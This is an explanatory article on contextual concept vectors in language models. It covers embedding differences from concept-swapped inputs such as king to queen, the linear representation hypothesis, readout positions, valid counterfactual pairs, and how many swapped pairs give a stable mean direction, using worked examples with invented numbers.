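# Concept vectors from swapped inputs: what embedding differences such as king to queen show about a model's representations

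## Embeddings and concept-swapped inputs

A contextual concept vector is the difference between a language model's internal representations of two texts that are identical except in one concept. For example, a model turns "The king addressed the crowd" and "The queen addressed the crowd" into lists of numbers, and subtracting the first sentence's numbers from the second's should leave a difference related to gender. Researchers compute these differences to study how a model represents gender, sentiment or truthfulness, and some add them back into a running model to change what it writes.

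The method draws on two older ideas. The first comes from computational linguists, who have long represented words as points in a space and looked for meaning in the distances and directions between them. The second is the controlled comparison, in which an experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and attributes the difference in outcome to the change. Both apply to language models, though the first applies less neatly than its most famous example, king to queen, suggests.

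### Words as vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and each vector has hundreds to thousands of numbers (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to an input or to one word of it, and e(x) denotes the embedding of an input x. The individual numbers usually have no clear interpretation, but the vector's position relative to other vectors matters. For example, in one set of embeddings that Jurafsky and Martin plot in *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), a standard textbook, "honey", "candy" and "chocolate" all lie close to "sweet".

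The best-known embedding methods compute the numbers in a word's vector from the words that occur near it in text. They rely on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts ("oculist" and "eye-doctor" both occur near "eye" and "examined"). Word2vec, a software package from 2013, starts with a random vector for every word. One of its algorithms then goes through a large body of text and, for each word, pulls its vector closer to those of nearby words and pushes it away from those of words drawn at random. After enough repetitions, words that occur near similar words have similar vectors, even though nobody has labeled "king" as male or royal. GloVe, a method from 2014, gets a comparable result from counts of how often words occur together across the whole text.

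Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds deposits share a vector. A contextual embedding depends on the surrounding words, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) illustrates the distinction with two sentences, one about a dog running along a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Static embeddings give "dog" the same vector in both, so a difference between the two vectors shows that the model uses context to some extent. ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, produce contextual embeddings, as do current language models.

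Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that builds contextual embeddings in layers. Each token starts as a fixed vector from a lookup table, combined with information about the token's position. Every layer then updates that vector in two steps. First, an operation called attention adds a weighted sum of information from the tokens in the context, with larger weights for tokens that match the current one better. Then a small network transforms the result at each position separately and adds its own output. Jurafsky and Martin give 12 to 96 or more as the usual number of layers. In their example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken, but if "wide" replaces "tired", it refers to the road. BERT uses the words on both sides, so its vector for "it" can differ between the two sentences. Most text-generating models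 use only the current word and earlier ones, so their vector for "it" is exactly the same in both sentences, which differ only after that word.

A transformer thus has a separate embedding at each layer for each word in a sentence, and the lowest of these is still static. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports, from a cluster analysis, that these input vectors hold a good deal of semantic information before the model adds any context.

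### The arithmetic of differences

Four small vectors are enough to show the operations that researchers apply to embeddings. The numbers here are invented, and they have two dimensions so that they fit on graph paper:

- man = (5, 1)
- woman = (9, 4)
- king = (2, 5)
- queen = (5, 9)

Subtraction works entry by entry. Woman minus man is (9 − 5, 4 − 1) = (4, 3), and queen minus king is (3, 4). Each difference is an arrow, and the one from "man" to "woman" goes four steps right and three up. Reversing the order flips the signs, so man minus woman is (−4, −3), which points the opposite way. For swapped texts, the convention is to subtract the original from the altered version, so changing king to queen gives queen minus king.

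The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (4, 3) that is √(16 + 9) = 5, and (3, 4) has the same length. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and the same direction. The unit vector for woman minus man is (0.8, 0.6).

To compare two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add up the products. This is the dot product, and for the two differences it comes to 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. It is large when the vectors point the same way, but it also grows when either of them gets longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length:

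cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a. The result ranges from 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the two gender differences it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

The cosine between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is 0.99 in this example because the two points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, even though they are five units apart. To measure whether king differs from queen in the way that man differs from woman, we need the cosine between the two difference vectors instead.

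The last operation is projection, which measures how much of a vector lies along a chosen direction. It is the dot product of the vector with the unit vector for that direction. Along (0.8, 0.6), the projection of "man" is 5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 4.6. The same calculation gives 4.6 for "king", 9.6 for "woman" and 9.4 for "queen". The projection separates the male words from the female ones and is almost unaffected by rank, although neither coordinate does that alone. Projection also applies to differences between vectors. The arrow from king to queen is 5 units long, and its projection onto the direction from man to woman is 4.8. The rest of the arrow, at right angles to that direction, has length 1.4.

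### King, queen and the idea of a direction

In January 2013 Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the paper that introduced the word2vec models, repeated a finding from slightly earlier work on another kind of neural network. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the closest word vector is that of "queen". With the invented numbers above, the sum is (2, 5) − (5, 1) + (9, 4) = (6, 8), and the nearest word is indeed "queen" at (5, 9). Moving the terms around gives the form that matters for concept vectors:

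e(queen) − e(king) ≈ e(woman) − e(man)

The sign in the middle means "roughly" because the sum is close to "queen" but not exactly equal to it. The search for the nearest word excludes the words used in the sum.

The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson had already proposed this geometry in 1973, as Jurafsky and Martin recount. They suggested that people could solve "apple is to tree as grape is to what?" by completing a parallelogram. Subtracting apple from tree and adding grape gives a point whose nearest word should be "vine". In 2013, researchers were surprised to find that embeddings trained only to predict words from their neighbours had this property for many relations. Paris minus France plus Italy ended up near Rome, and biggest minus big plus small ended up near smallest. Mikolov and his co-authors later designed their models to preserve such regularities. How often the arithmetic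 succeeds depends heavily on the relation and the test.

Barolo offers an informal reason why the pattern might arise. "King" and "queen" both occur in royal contexts, while "king" and "man" both occur in contexts typical of men. If the contexts of "king" differ from those of "queen" in much the same way as the contexts of "man" differ from those of "woman", then a method that derives vectors from contexts should produce similar vector differences for the two pairs.

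The vector from king to queen starts to look like a direction for a concept when the same vector also leads from man to woman. One pair isn't enough, because any two points have a difference. With both pairs, a single vector v gives e(queen) ≈ e(king) + v and e(woman) ≈ e(man) + v. This v can't be about royalty, since the second pair has none. Both pairs change from male to female, so Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) call v a "gender vector" in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

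If such a gender vector exists, projecting a word's embedding onto it should measure how male or female the embedding is, and adding it to a male word's embedding should give the embedding of the female counterpart. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates this with a plane that has one axis for gender and another for royalty, in which "king" is the sum of a male part and a royal part. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) combined several differences, including she minus he and woman minus man, into one "gender direction".

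The general claim that neural networks represent the features of their inputs as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also object that the claim is not well defined until someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the exact feature and the data. The place hardly needed specifying for static embeddings, because each word had only one vector.

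### From pairs of words to pairs of inputs

A contextual model gives "king" a different vector in each context and at each layer. The vector for "king" in "The king signed the decree" differs between layers 10 and 11, and both differ from the vectors for the chess piece in "The king moved out of check". Ethayarajh measured this variation in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. For words that occur in at least five different contexts, he computed the average cosine similarity between vectors of the same word. This similarity tended to fall from lower layers to higher ones in all three models. He also found that the best single vector for a word would account, on average, for less than 5 percent of the variance across its occurrences. Words such as "the" and "of", which have few senses but appear in many contexts, were among the most variable, so the models do not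 simply assign one vector to each dictionary sense.

Subtracting one word's vector from another's does not isolate a concept when the words come from different contexts. Suppose a researcher takes "queen" from a report on a coronation and "king" from a chess manual. The difference between the two vectors will reflect gender, but also chess, the style of the manual and the position of each word in its sentence. Averaging over many occurrences of each word would reduce the accidental differences but not the systematic ones, since texts about kings and texts about queens differ in more than the gender of the monarch.

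A concept swap is an edit that changes the value of one concept in an input and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. It yields a swapped pair of whole inputs (x, x'), which may differ in only one word, and the contextual concept vector is e(x') − e(x). *MindCraft* (2025) describes the swap in terms of causal inference, as an intervention on one token with the surrounding context held constant. In its example, "The movie was great" becomes "The movie was terrible", and the method compares the vectors at the last token of the input.

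Working with whole inputs also requires a choice that static embeddings don't, which is the readout position, the word or token at which the researcher takes the embedding. It can be the swapped word, the last token, an average over the text, or a word that the edit did not touch. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) used the last option, swapping "he" and "she" in 400 sentences and comparing ELMo's vectors for the occupation words in them. A static embedding such as word2vec gives "secretary" the same vector in both versions of a sentence, so the difference would always be zero. In ELMo, the pronoun can change the noun's vector, and the difference shows by how much and in which direction.

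The difference between a sentence's embeddings with "king" and with "queen" may record more than gender, because the words differ in other ways and changing a word can affect how a model represents the rest of the sentence. The first question is therefore what a single difference contains. The second is how to combine hundreds of differences into one vector, since one sentence is weak evidence for a claim about a concept. The options are to average them or to find the direction along which they vary most. Both methods produce a vector even when the differences point in unrelated directions, so the third question, which needs its own measurements, is whether the individual differences agree. What the directions show about gender in a particular model depends on the answers to all three questions.

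## The difference vector of a single input

Let d(x) stand for the contextual concept vector of one swapped pair (x, x'):

d(x) = e(x') − e(x)

The difference vector depends on four choices that the formula leaves open: the rule that turns x into x', the model, the layer and the readout position. Two studies of "the gender difference" in the same sentence can therefore find different vectors and both be correct.

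A swap rule is a function from texts to texts. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) calls it an intervention. The paper's simplest intervention replaces every word on a list of gendered words with its partner, so "he" becomes "she" and "she" becomes "he". Because the rule swaps in both directions, researchers have to keep track of signs before they compare differences. Many texts contain no gendered words, so the rule leaves them unchanged and d(x) = 0. One example is "The ruler of a kingdom is a", from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), where the next word could be "king" or "queen". The paper's mathematical model of text gives gender a third value, unknown, for such cases.

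The layer affects the length of d(x) as well as its direction. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) reports that the average length of GPT-2's embeddings grows more than 100-fold across its layers. So a longer difference at layer 10 than at layer 2 is weak evidence that gender matters more at layer 10, unless the researcher first divides each difference by the typical length of an embedding at that layer.

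### The readout position

*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* took ELMo's embeddings at the occupation words, so it compared "secretary" in the original sentence with "secretary" in the swapped one. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, also used ELMo but took the embeddings at the swapped word itself, so they compared "he" with "she".

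*How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) shows that a transformer's embedding of a token is a sum of four terms: a static embedding of the token, what attention has added, what the small networks in each layer have added, and accumulated constants. At the swapped word, the static term changes from that of "king" to that of "queen". This part of d(x) would be there even if the model ignored the rest of the sentence. At any other word, the token is the same in both versions, so the static term cancels, apart from some rescaling between layers. The rest of d(x) there is information that the model has carried over from the swapped word.

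In a left-to-right model, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so d(x) is exactly zero at every token before the swap. This is why "it" had the same vector in both sentences about the chicken. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another, and skips the positions before the first changed token because copying there would change nothing.

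This rules out some designs that work in ELMo, which reads in both directions. The occupation study includes the sentence "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake". In GPT-2 or Llama, the difference at "secretary" is zero, however much the model associates secretaries with women. To study that association in such a model, a researcher would have to put the pronoun before the occupation or choose a later readout position.

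Many researchers choose the last token, which is the only one with access to the whole text in a left-to-right model. But which token is last can depend on punctuation. In the film review from *MindCraft*, it is the swapped adjective ("great" or "terrible") if the text has no full stop. If the text ends with a full stop, the last token is the same in both versions, so any difference between its two vectors comes from earlier tokens.

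Another option is to average over all tokens, which gives the average of the differences at each position. If every word in the sentence about the secretary is one token, six of the ten differences are zero in a left-to-right model, which shrinks the average. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes more generally that averages dilute signals that are strong in only a few tokens. Taking the maximum of each entry over all tokens preserves such signals but is more sensitive to outliers. In its tests on corporate-responsibility topics, the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content.

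BERT's training prepares a special token to represent the whole text. *PoolBench* (2026) points out that training on next-word prediction singles out no such position, so the position to take a vector from has to be chosen by experiment. This choice can have large effects. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracted concept vectors at different tokens and added them to a running model to change its output. For moods, this worked about 73 percent of the time with vectors from the formatting marker that opens the header of a chat turn, and 99 percent of the time with vectors from the marker that closes the header.

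The best position also depends on the layer. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes embeddings at the concept word itself because it studies early layers, where the model has moved little information about the word to other positions. A small d(x) at the last token of an early layer may only mean that the information hasn't reached that position yet.

### Three parts of one difference

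Even with all four choices fixed, d(x) mixes several things. Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and we take them at the swapped word, in two sentence frames and for two word pairs. In "The crowd greeted the ___", let "king" have the embedding (3, 4) and "queen" (6, 10), so that d(x) = (3, 6). The other entries in this table, also invented, come from the same kind of subtraction:

| Swap | "The doctor examined the ___" | "The crowd greeted the ___" | Average |
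|---|---|---|---|
| man to woman | (4, 3) | (6, 3) | (5, 3) |
| king to queen | (3, 4) | (3, 6) | (3, 5) |

The average of all four differences is (4, 4). This is the part that all the inputs share. The king–queen pair has an average of (3, 5), which departs from the shared part by (−1, 1). That departure is due to the particular words, since it remains after averaging over the frames. In the frame with the crowd, the king–queen difference departs from its own average by a further (0, 1), which is due to the interaction between the words and the context. So

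(3, 6) = (4, 4) + (−1, 1) + (0, 1)

The squared lengths of the four differences add up to 140. The shared part accounts for 128 of this, or 91 percent, the particular words for 8 and the context for 4. In this invented model, the shared vector is a good summary of any single difference. If the single differences departed further from the shared vector, it could still be (4, 4) and describe none of the inputs well.

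Statisticians call this kind of split an analysis of variance, and several studies apply it to embeddings. Song and Zhong write each embedding as the sum of a global mean, an effect of its position, an effect of the text it belongs to, and a remainder. When two versions of a text have the same number of tokens, subtracting one embedding from the other at the same position cancels the global mean and the position effect. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) has a setup closer to the table above. Its small models have six embeddings per context, for three variables that can each be plus or minus. The six embeddings vary along at most five dimensions: two for the variable, one for the sign, and two for the interaction between variable and sign. Subtracting each variable's minus embedding from its plus embedding removes the two dimensions for the variable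 and leaves a shared difference and each variable's departure from it.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tests whether a model's internal vectors are the sum of an effect of the task and an effect of the current token. It measures the fraction of the explained variance that comes from the interaction between the two. A small fraction means that addition describes the vectors well.

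A researcher cannot tell from a single difference, such as (3, 6), how much of it is shared with other inputs, so calling it "the gender vector" is a guess about inputs the researcher has not looked at.

The shared part may also contain more than gender, because it includes everything the swaps have in common. For example, *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* reports that male pronouns occur about three times as often as female ones in ELMo's training text. A swap from "he" to "she" therefore also goes from a more common word to a rarer one. If most pairs in a list do the same, the shared part could include a vector for rarity, and adding more such pairs would not remove it.

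### What a valid pair must leave unchanged

Lu and colleagues require the two members of a pair to differ only, or nearly only, in how they express the target concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) turns this into a condition on the model's predictions. It defines a concept as a factor of variation that can be changed in isolation, and calls two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations of male or female with English or French. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, since a word can't undergo both.

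Their example of a pair is "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", with the comma inviting the model to continue. Let W = 1 stand for a female continuation and Z for the value of any concept that is causally separable from gender. The pair has to meet two conditions:

P(W = 1 | x') / P(W = 1 | x) > 1

P(W, Z | x') / P(W, Z | x) = P(W | x') / P(W | x)

The upper line requires the swap to make a female continuation more likely. The lower one requires that, among female continuations and among male ones, the proportions of everything else stay the same. With invented probabilities for four possible next words, a valid pair could look like this:

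| Next word | After "He is ..." | After "She is ..." |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| queen | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| roi | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| reine | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The swap raises the probability of a female word from 0.20 to 0.80. French words have a tenth of the total probability of the male words and a tenth of that of the female words, before and after the swap. If "reine" had instead risen to 0.20 and "queen" only to 0.60, French words would have a quarter of the female words' probability, and the swap would have changed the language as well as the gender.

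Park and colleagues say that a concept has an embedding representation if the differences d(x) for all valid pairs are positive multiples of one vector. The differences can then vary in length but not in direction. This definition is an ideal, and how closely real differences match it has to be measured.

The condition is also much stricter than it looks, because it has to hold for every separable concept at once, including tense, tone, century and topic. After "She is the monarch of England," a model might give more weight to words about the sixteenth century, because reigning queens have been few and some of the most famous lived then. The swap would then be invalid for that model, even though its wording changes only the gender. Park and colleagues say that pairs of prompts that meet their definition are difficult to find in practice. Jiang and colleagues agree, and add that even people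 find such sentences hard to construct.

Jiang and colleagues used two substitutes. The first was the same sentences from books in two languages. They took 150 random samples for each of four language pairs and dropped texts shorter than 20 tokens or longer than 150. The second was the Winograd Schema dataset, whose sentence pairs differ in one or two words that change how a reader resolves an ambiguity. The number of edited words is a poor guide to whether a swap isolates one concept, because a translation changes almost every word but ideally only one concept, while the few words edited in a Winograd pair change something different in each pair.

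Some researchers use near matches instead of exact pairs. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, so *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) pairs images of the two digits one to one so that the total distance between their embeddings is as small as possible. For text, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each token from texts with a property to the nearest token from texts without it. Both treat closeness in the embedding space as a sign that the other concepts match. This is plausible, but the method selects pairs for having similar embeddings and then studies the difference between those embeddings, so it will tend to favour small differences.

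### Why pairs of output words are easier to find

A language model has a second set of vectors, for the words it can produce. Each possible next word y has an unembedding vector u(y), and the model scores the word by taking the dot product of u(y) with the embedding e(x) of the text so far (here the final one, at the last token). The probability of y is proportional to exp(e(x) · u(y)). In the ratio of two probabilities the constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

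log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = e(x) · (u(queen) − u(king))

The difference between the two unembedding vectors is therefore the direction in which the embedding has to move for "queen" to become more likely relative to "king". Park and colleagues say that a concept has an unembedding representation if the differences for all its word pairs, such as king and queen or man and woman, are positive multiples of one vector.

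By the same equation, the difference d(x) for a valid pair has a positive dot product with the gender difference between output words, u(queen) − u(king), and a dot product of zero with the language difference, u(roi) − u(king). The first dot product is the change in the log ratio of "queen" to "king" when the input is swapped. In the table above, that ratio goes from 1/4 to 4, so the dot product is log 16, or about 2.77. The ratio of "roi" to "king" is 1/9 both times, so the second dot product is zero.

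Pairs of output words are easier to obtain because they have no context to hold constant. Each word has one unembedding vector, with no layer or readout position to choose, and its gender is usually clear from the word itself. Linguists have also compiled lists of suitable pairs. Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 concepts from one of these, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, and tested how well the differences align. They then used a specially chosen inner product to derive embedding directions from the unembedding ones, so they did not need to find pairs of contexts.

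Only single tokens have unembedding vectors, and Llama 2, the model Park and colleagues used, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess". Splits like this left them with 11 pairs for gender. Some tokens also have more than one use. The token "est" is a French word, but it is also the first piece of "estuary" and "estrogen", and Park and colleagues write that such overlaps add a lot of noise which they can't remove. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which handles multi-token words, builds one representation from a set of tokens that mean "female" and another from a set that mean "male", and takes the difference between the two. More fundamentally, an unembedding difference describes how a model chooses between "king" and "queen" as its next word. How it represents a king in text it has already processed is a separate question, which d(x) addresses more directly.

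### Hard cases for the swap

Swapping words using a list of pairs works well on "The king addressed the crowd". It fails on other ordinary sentences, though the result is often still fluent English.

Replacing "king" with "queen" in the chess sentence "The king moved out of check" describes an impossible move, because only a king can be in check. The two pieces also move differently. A difference vector for this pair would contain information about the rules of chess, and perhaps very little about gender. Playing cards cause the same problem. Park and colleagues tested their directions on 15 openings that "king" should complete, including "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", where the queen is another card rather than a female king.

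The list turns "queen bee" into "king bee", which names no real member of a hive. The male bee is a drone, but a drone doesn't have the queen's role in the colony, so swapping in "drone" would change both sex and role. In Park and colleagues' terms, sex and role are not causally separable here, because no male bee has the queen's role. Swapping "king-size" gives "queen-size", which is a real word but means a smaller bed. A grammar check would pass both the chess sentence and the bed sentence, so a researcher has to check whether the gendered word refers to someone of that gender and, if it doesn't, leave the word alone or drop the sentence.

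"Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, give the example "her teacher was proud of her", which should become "his teacher was proud of him". Lu and colleagues choose between the two with part-of-speech tags, as does *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023). The correct choice gives a valid sentence, but the difference vector still depends on whether "her" is paired with "him" or "his". With static vectors, e(her) − e(him) and e(her) − e(his) differ by exactly e(his) − e(him), which is a grammatical difference.

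A swap can change every gendered word correctly and still produce an odd sentence, as when "The king stroked his beard" becomes "The queen stroked her beard". *Counter-GAP* (2023) treats a swapped text as invalid if it contradicts common knowledge, for instance by changing the gender of a historical person, or if the change of meaning alters who a pronoun refers to. A bearded queen is unusual but possible, so beards and gender are causally separable, though strongly correlated. Removing the beard would change a second concept. Keeping it limits the edit to gender but leaves a cue that still suggests a man, so d(x) at a later word may also reflect the conflict between the cues or the rarity of the scene.

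Names create similar conflicts. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) checked 500 sentences from a word-list swap and found 22 (4.4 percent) incorrect. Most of the errors were mismatched references, such as a man's name followed by "she". Lu and colleagues avoid this by leaving gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth". Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap the names too. They match 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender, since replacing James with Sybil would exchange a common name for a rare one. They also have to recognize when "Rose" or "Mark" is an ordinary noun. Swapping names keeps more sentences usable, but a name can also suggest ethnicity or a famous person, so the swap usually changes more than gender.

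If a sentence contains several gendered words, the swap rule has to specify whose gender to change and identify the words that refer to that person. Swapping every gendered word in "The king told his daughter that she would rule" gives "The queen told her son that he would rule". This changes the monarch from male to female and the child from female to male, and the two changes may partly cancel at the last token. Changing only the monarch gives "The queen told her daughter that she would rule", which is closer to a swap of one concept but is ambiguous, because "she" could now refer to the queen.

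Finally, many models split some words into several tokens. Basta and colleagues chose ELMo partly because it gives each word a single vector. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, use recent models that do split words, and average the vectors of the pieces. In a left-to-right model, though, the vector for "prin" can't reflect the "cess" that follows, so half of the average for "princess" comes from a token that could also begin "principal". Using only the vector of the last piece avoids this. With either method, replacing a one-token word with a two-token word still moves every later word one position along, so position effects no longer cancel. Song and Zhong found that these effects are large in GPT-2 and much smaller in Llama 2. They also found that the effects change smoothly from one position to the next, so a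 shift of one position should usually add little to d(x), but pairs with equal numbers of tokens avoid the problem altogether.

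## The mean difference over many inputs

Averaging over many swapped pairs keeps the part of the difference that all the inputs share and shrinks the parts due to particular words and sentences. Let D be a distribution of inputs, which specifies the texts that can occur and how often. The mean difference is the expected value of the contextual concept vector over D:

m = E[d(x)] = E[e(x') − e(x)]

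Nobody can embed every text in D, so researchers draw n inputs from it and compute an estimate:

m̂ = (1/n) [d(x₁) + d(x₂) + ... + d(xₙ)]

Taking the mean difference over many inputs is a common way to compute a concept direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early method, Activation Addition, that subtracts the embeddings of a single pair of prompts, and a successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, that averages the differences over many pairs.

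Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for turning e(x) into e(x'), in the sense that it minimizes the average squared error. The reason is that, for any vector v,

E|d(x) − v|² = E|d(x) − m|² + |m − v|²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m. The theorem is about distances between embeddings, so it does not guarantee that adding m while a model is running changes the model's text as intended.

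### Why the pairing drops out

The mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the means of the two groups:

(1/n) Σ [e(xᵢ') − e(xᵢ)]
= (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ') − (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ)

The second line doesn't depend on which x' belongs to which x, so re-pairing the same inputs doesn't change the mean difference. With the invented word vectors from the first section, woman minus man is (4, 3) and queen minus king is (3, 4), which average to (3.5, 3.5). If we pair the words wrongly, queen minus man is (0, 8) and woman minus king is (7, −1), which also average to (3.5, 3.5).

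The individual differences change with the pairing. Differences from correct pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and those from wrong pairs −0.14. Braun notes that measures of how well the differences agree therefore depend on the pairing, even though the mean does not. The principal components of the differences also depend on it, and *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for pairs as a limitation of using them.

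### What swapping adds

Even if the pairing doesn't matter, a researcher still needs the swaps. Subtracting the means of 1,000 sentences about women and 1,000 unrelated sentences about men would not isolate gender, because the two groups will differ in other ways too, as the coronation report and the chess manual do.

Suppose that 80 percent of the naturally occurring female sentences in a collection mention nursing, and 20 percent of the male ones do. Suppose also that the model's embeddings are simple sums: a common vector b, plus a gender vector g if the sentence is about a woman, plus a nursing vector v if it mentions nursing. Then

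mean of female sentences = b + g + 0.8v
mean of male sentences = b + 0.2v
difference = g + 0.6v

If g and v have equal lengths and are at right angles, the mean difference, g + 0.6v, is 31 degrees away from g. Collecting more sentences won't reduce this angle, because it only makes the estimate of that vector more precise.

The researcher could instead create the male sentences by swapping the gender in each of the 1,000 female sentences. If 800 of the female sentences mention nursing, 800 of the male ones do too. Both means then contain 0.8v, which cancels when they are subtracted, and the difference is g. Every other property of the contexts that the swap leaves unchanged also cancels, including properties the researcher hasn't thought of.

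The nursing part does not cancel if the model associates gender with nursing. Neither "She works at the hospital" nor "He works at the hospital" mentions a nurse, but the model may represent the first as closer to nursing. If this adds 0.1v to the female versions on average, the mean difference is g + 0.1v. The 0.1v is the model's response to the pronoun, whereas the 0.6v came from how the researcher collected the sentences. A researcher studying gender bias would want to measure the 0.1v and exclude the 0.6v.

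Real collections have imbalances of this kind. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) examined OntoNotes, annotated text used to train systems that work out who a pronoun refers to, and found that male mentions were more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the label "male" has a correlation of about 0.78 in absolute value with wearing lipstick, according to *MANCE* (2026). *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) discusses a case close to the nursing example, a transformation of GPT-2-XL's internal vectors that aligns the mean and covariance of male biographies with those of female ones. It cites earlier work in which such transformations also changed people's professions.

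Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared matched and unmatched questions directly. They wanted directions for situations in which a model should decline to answer, such as a question about a novel that doesn't exist. Their matched questions share a template and differ only in the title or another phrase, while their unmatched questions come from separately collected datasets. When they added the resulting directions to a 4-billion-parameter model, the matched ones had a larger effect on how often it declined, for all three kinds of question they studied. However, they built their test questions from templates in the same way as the matched data, which may have favoured the matched directions.

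When no matched texts exist, a common fallback is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that have the property, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains. If a share p of the dataset has the property, the overall mean is p times the mean with the property plus (1 − p) times the mean without it. Subtracting this from the mean with the property gives (1 − p) times the ordinary difference of means, which is a shorter vector in the same direction, so any nursing component remains in the same proportion.

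### How many pairs are enough

Even with perfect swaps, an average over n pairs differs from m by chance. Let T be the total variance of the differences, E|d(x) − m|². Averaging n independent pairs divides it by n, so the error m̂ − m has an expected squared length of T/n. If the variation is spread over many dimensions, the error is nearly at right angles to m, and Pythagoras' theorem gives |m̂|² ≈ |m|² + T/n. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true mean is then

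cosine ≈ |m| / √(|m|² + T/n)

For |m| = 1 and T = 25, this gives:

| Pairs (n) | Cosine with the true mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

A single difference is almost at right angles to the mean here, but averaging 1,000 of them gives the mean's direction to within about 9 degrees. An accurate estimate of the mean is therefore not evidence that the individual differences point the same way.

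In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) derive the same 1/n rule for the difference between the mean of a fixed set of concept examples and the mean of N random examples, so doubling N halves the variance. They varied N from 10 to 300 with models of images, tables, text, and images combined with text, and the variance fell approximately as predicted in all four.

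Braun tested how many pairs the direction needs to become stable, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 36 datasets about the behaviour of an AI assistant. He computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from smaller random subsets, 25 of each size. For most datasets, the cosine with the reference vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. By the formula, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs means T is about 23 times |m|², so the invented ratio of 25 is realistic. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the agreement is slightly higher than it would be with fresh data.

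The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose that 16 of the 25 units of variance come from the choice of words and 9 from the sentences. A researcher who uses 10 word pairs in 100 sentences each has 1,000 differences, but only 10 independent draws of words. The squared error is 16/10 + 9/1,000, or about 1.6, and the cosine is 0.62 instead of the 0.99 expected from 1,000 independent pairs. Adding word pairs would raise the cosine much more than adding sentences, which reduces only the 9/1,000 term.

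Even if the true mean is zero, the estimate has a typical length of √(T/n), which is 0.5 with 100 pairs, so it helps to compare the swap with an irrelevant edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) did this for model outputs, comparing gender swaps in medical exam questions with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the effects of the two edits on the output probabilities did not differ significantly (0.101 for swaps and 0.096 for paraphrases on a standard measure of divergence). In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swaps had a significantly larger effect (0.041 against 0.032). For embeddings, the equivalent check is to compute the mean difference for the same number of paraphrases and see whether it is much shorter than the mean difference for the swaps.

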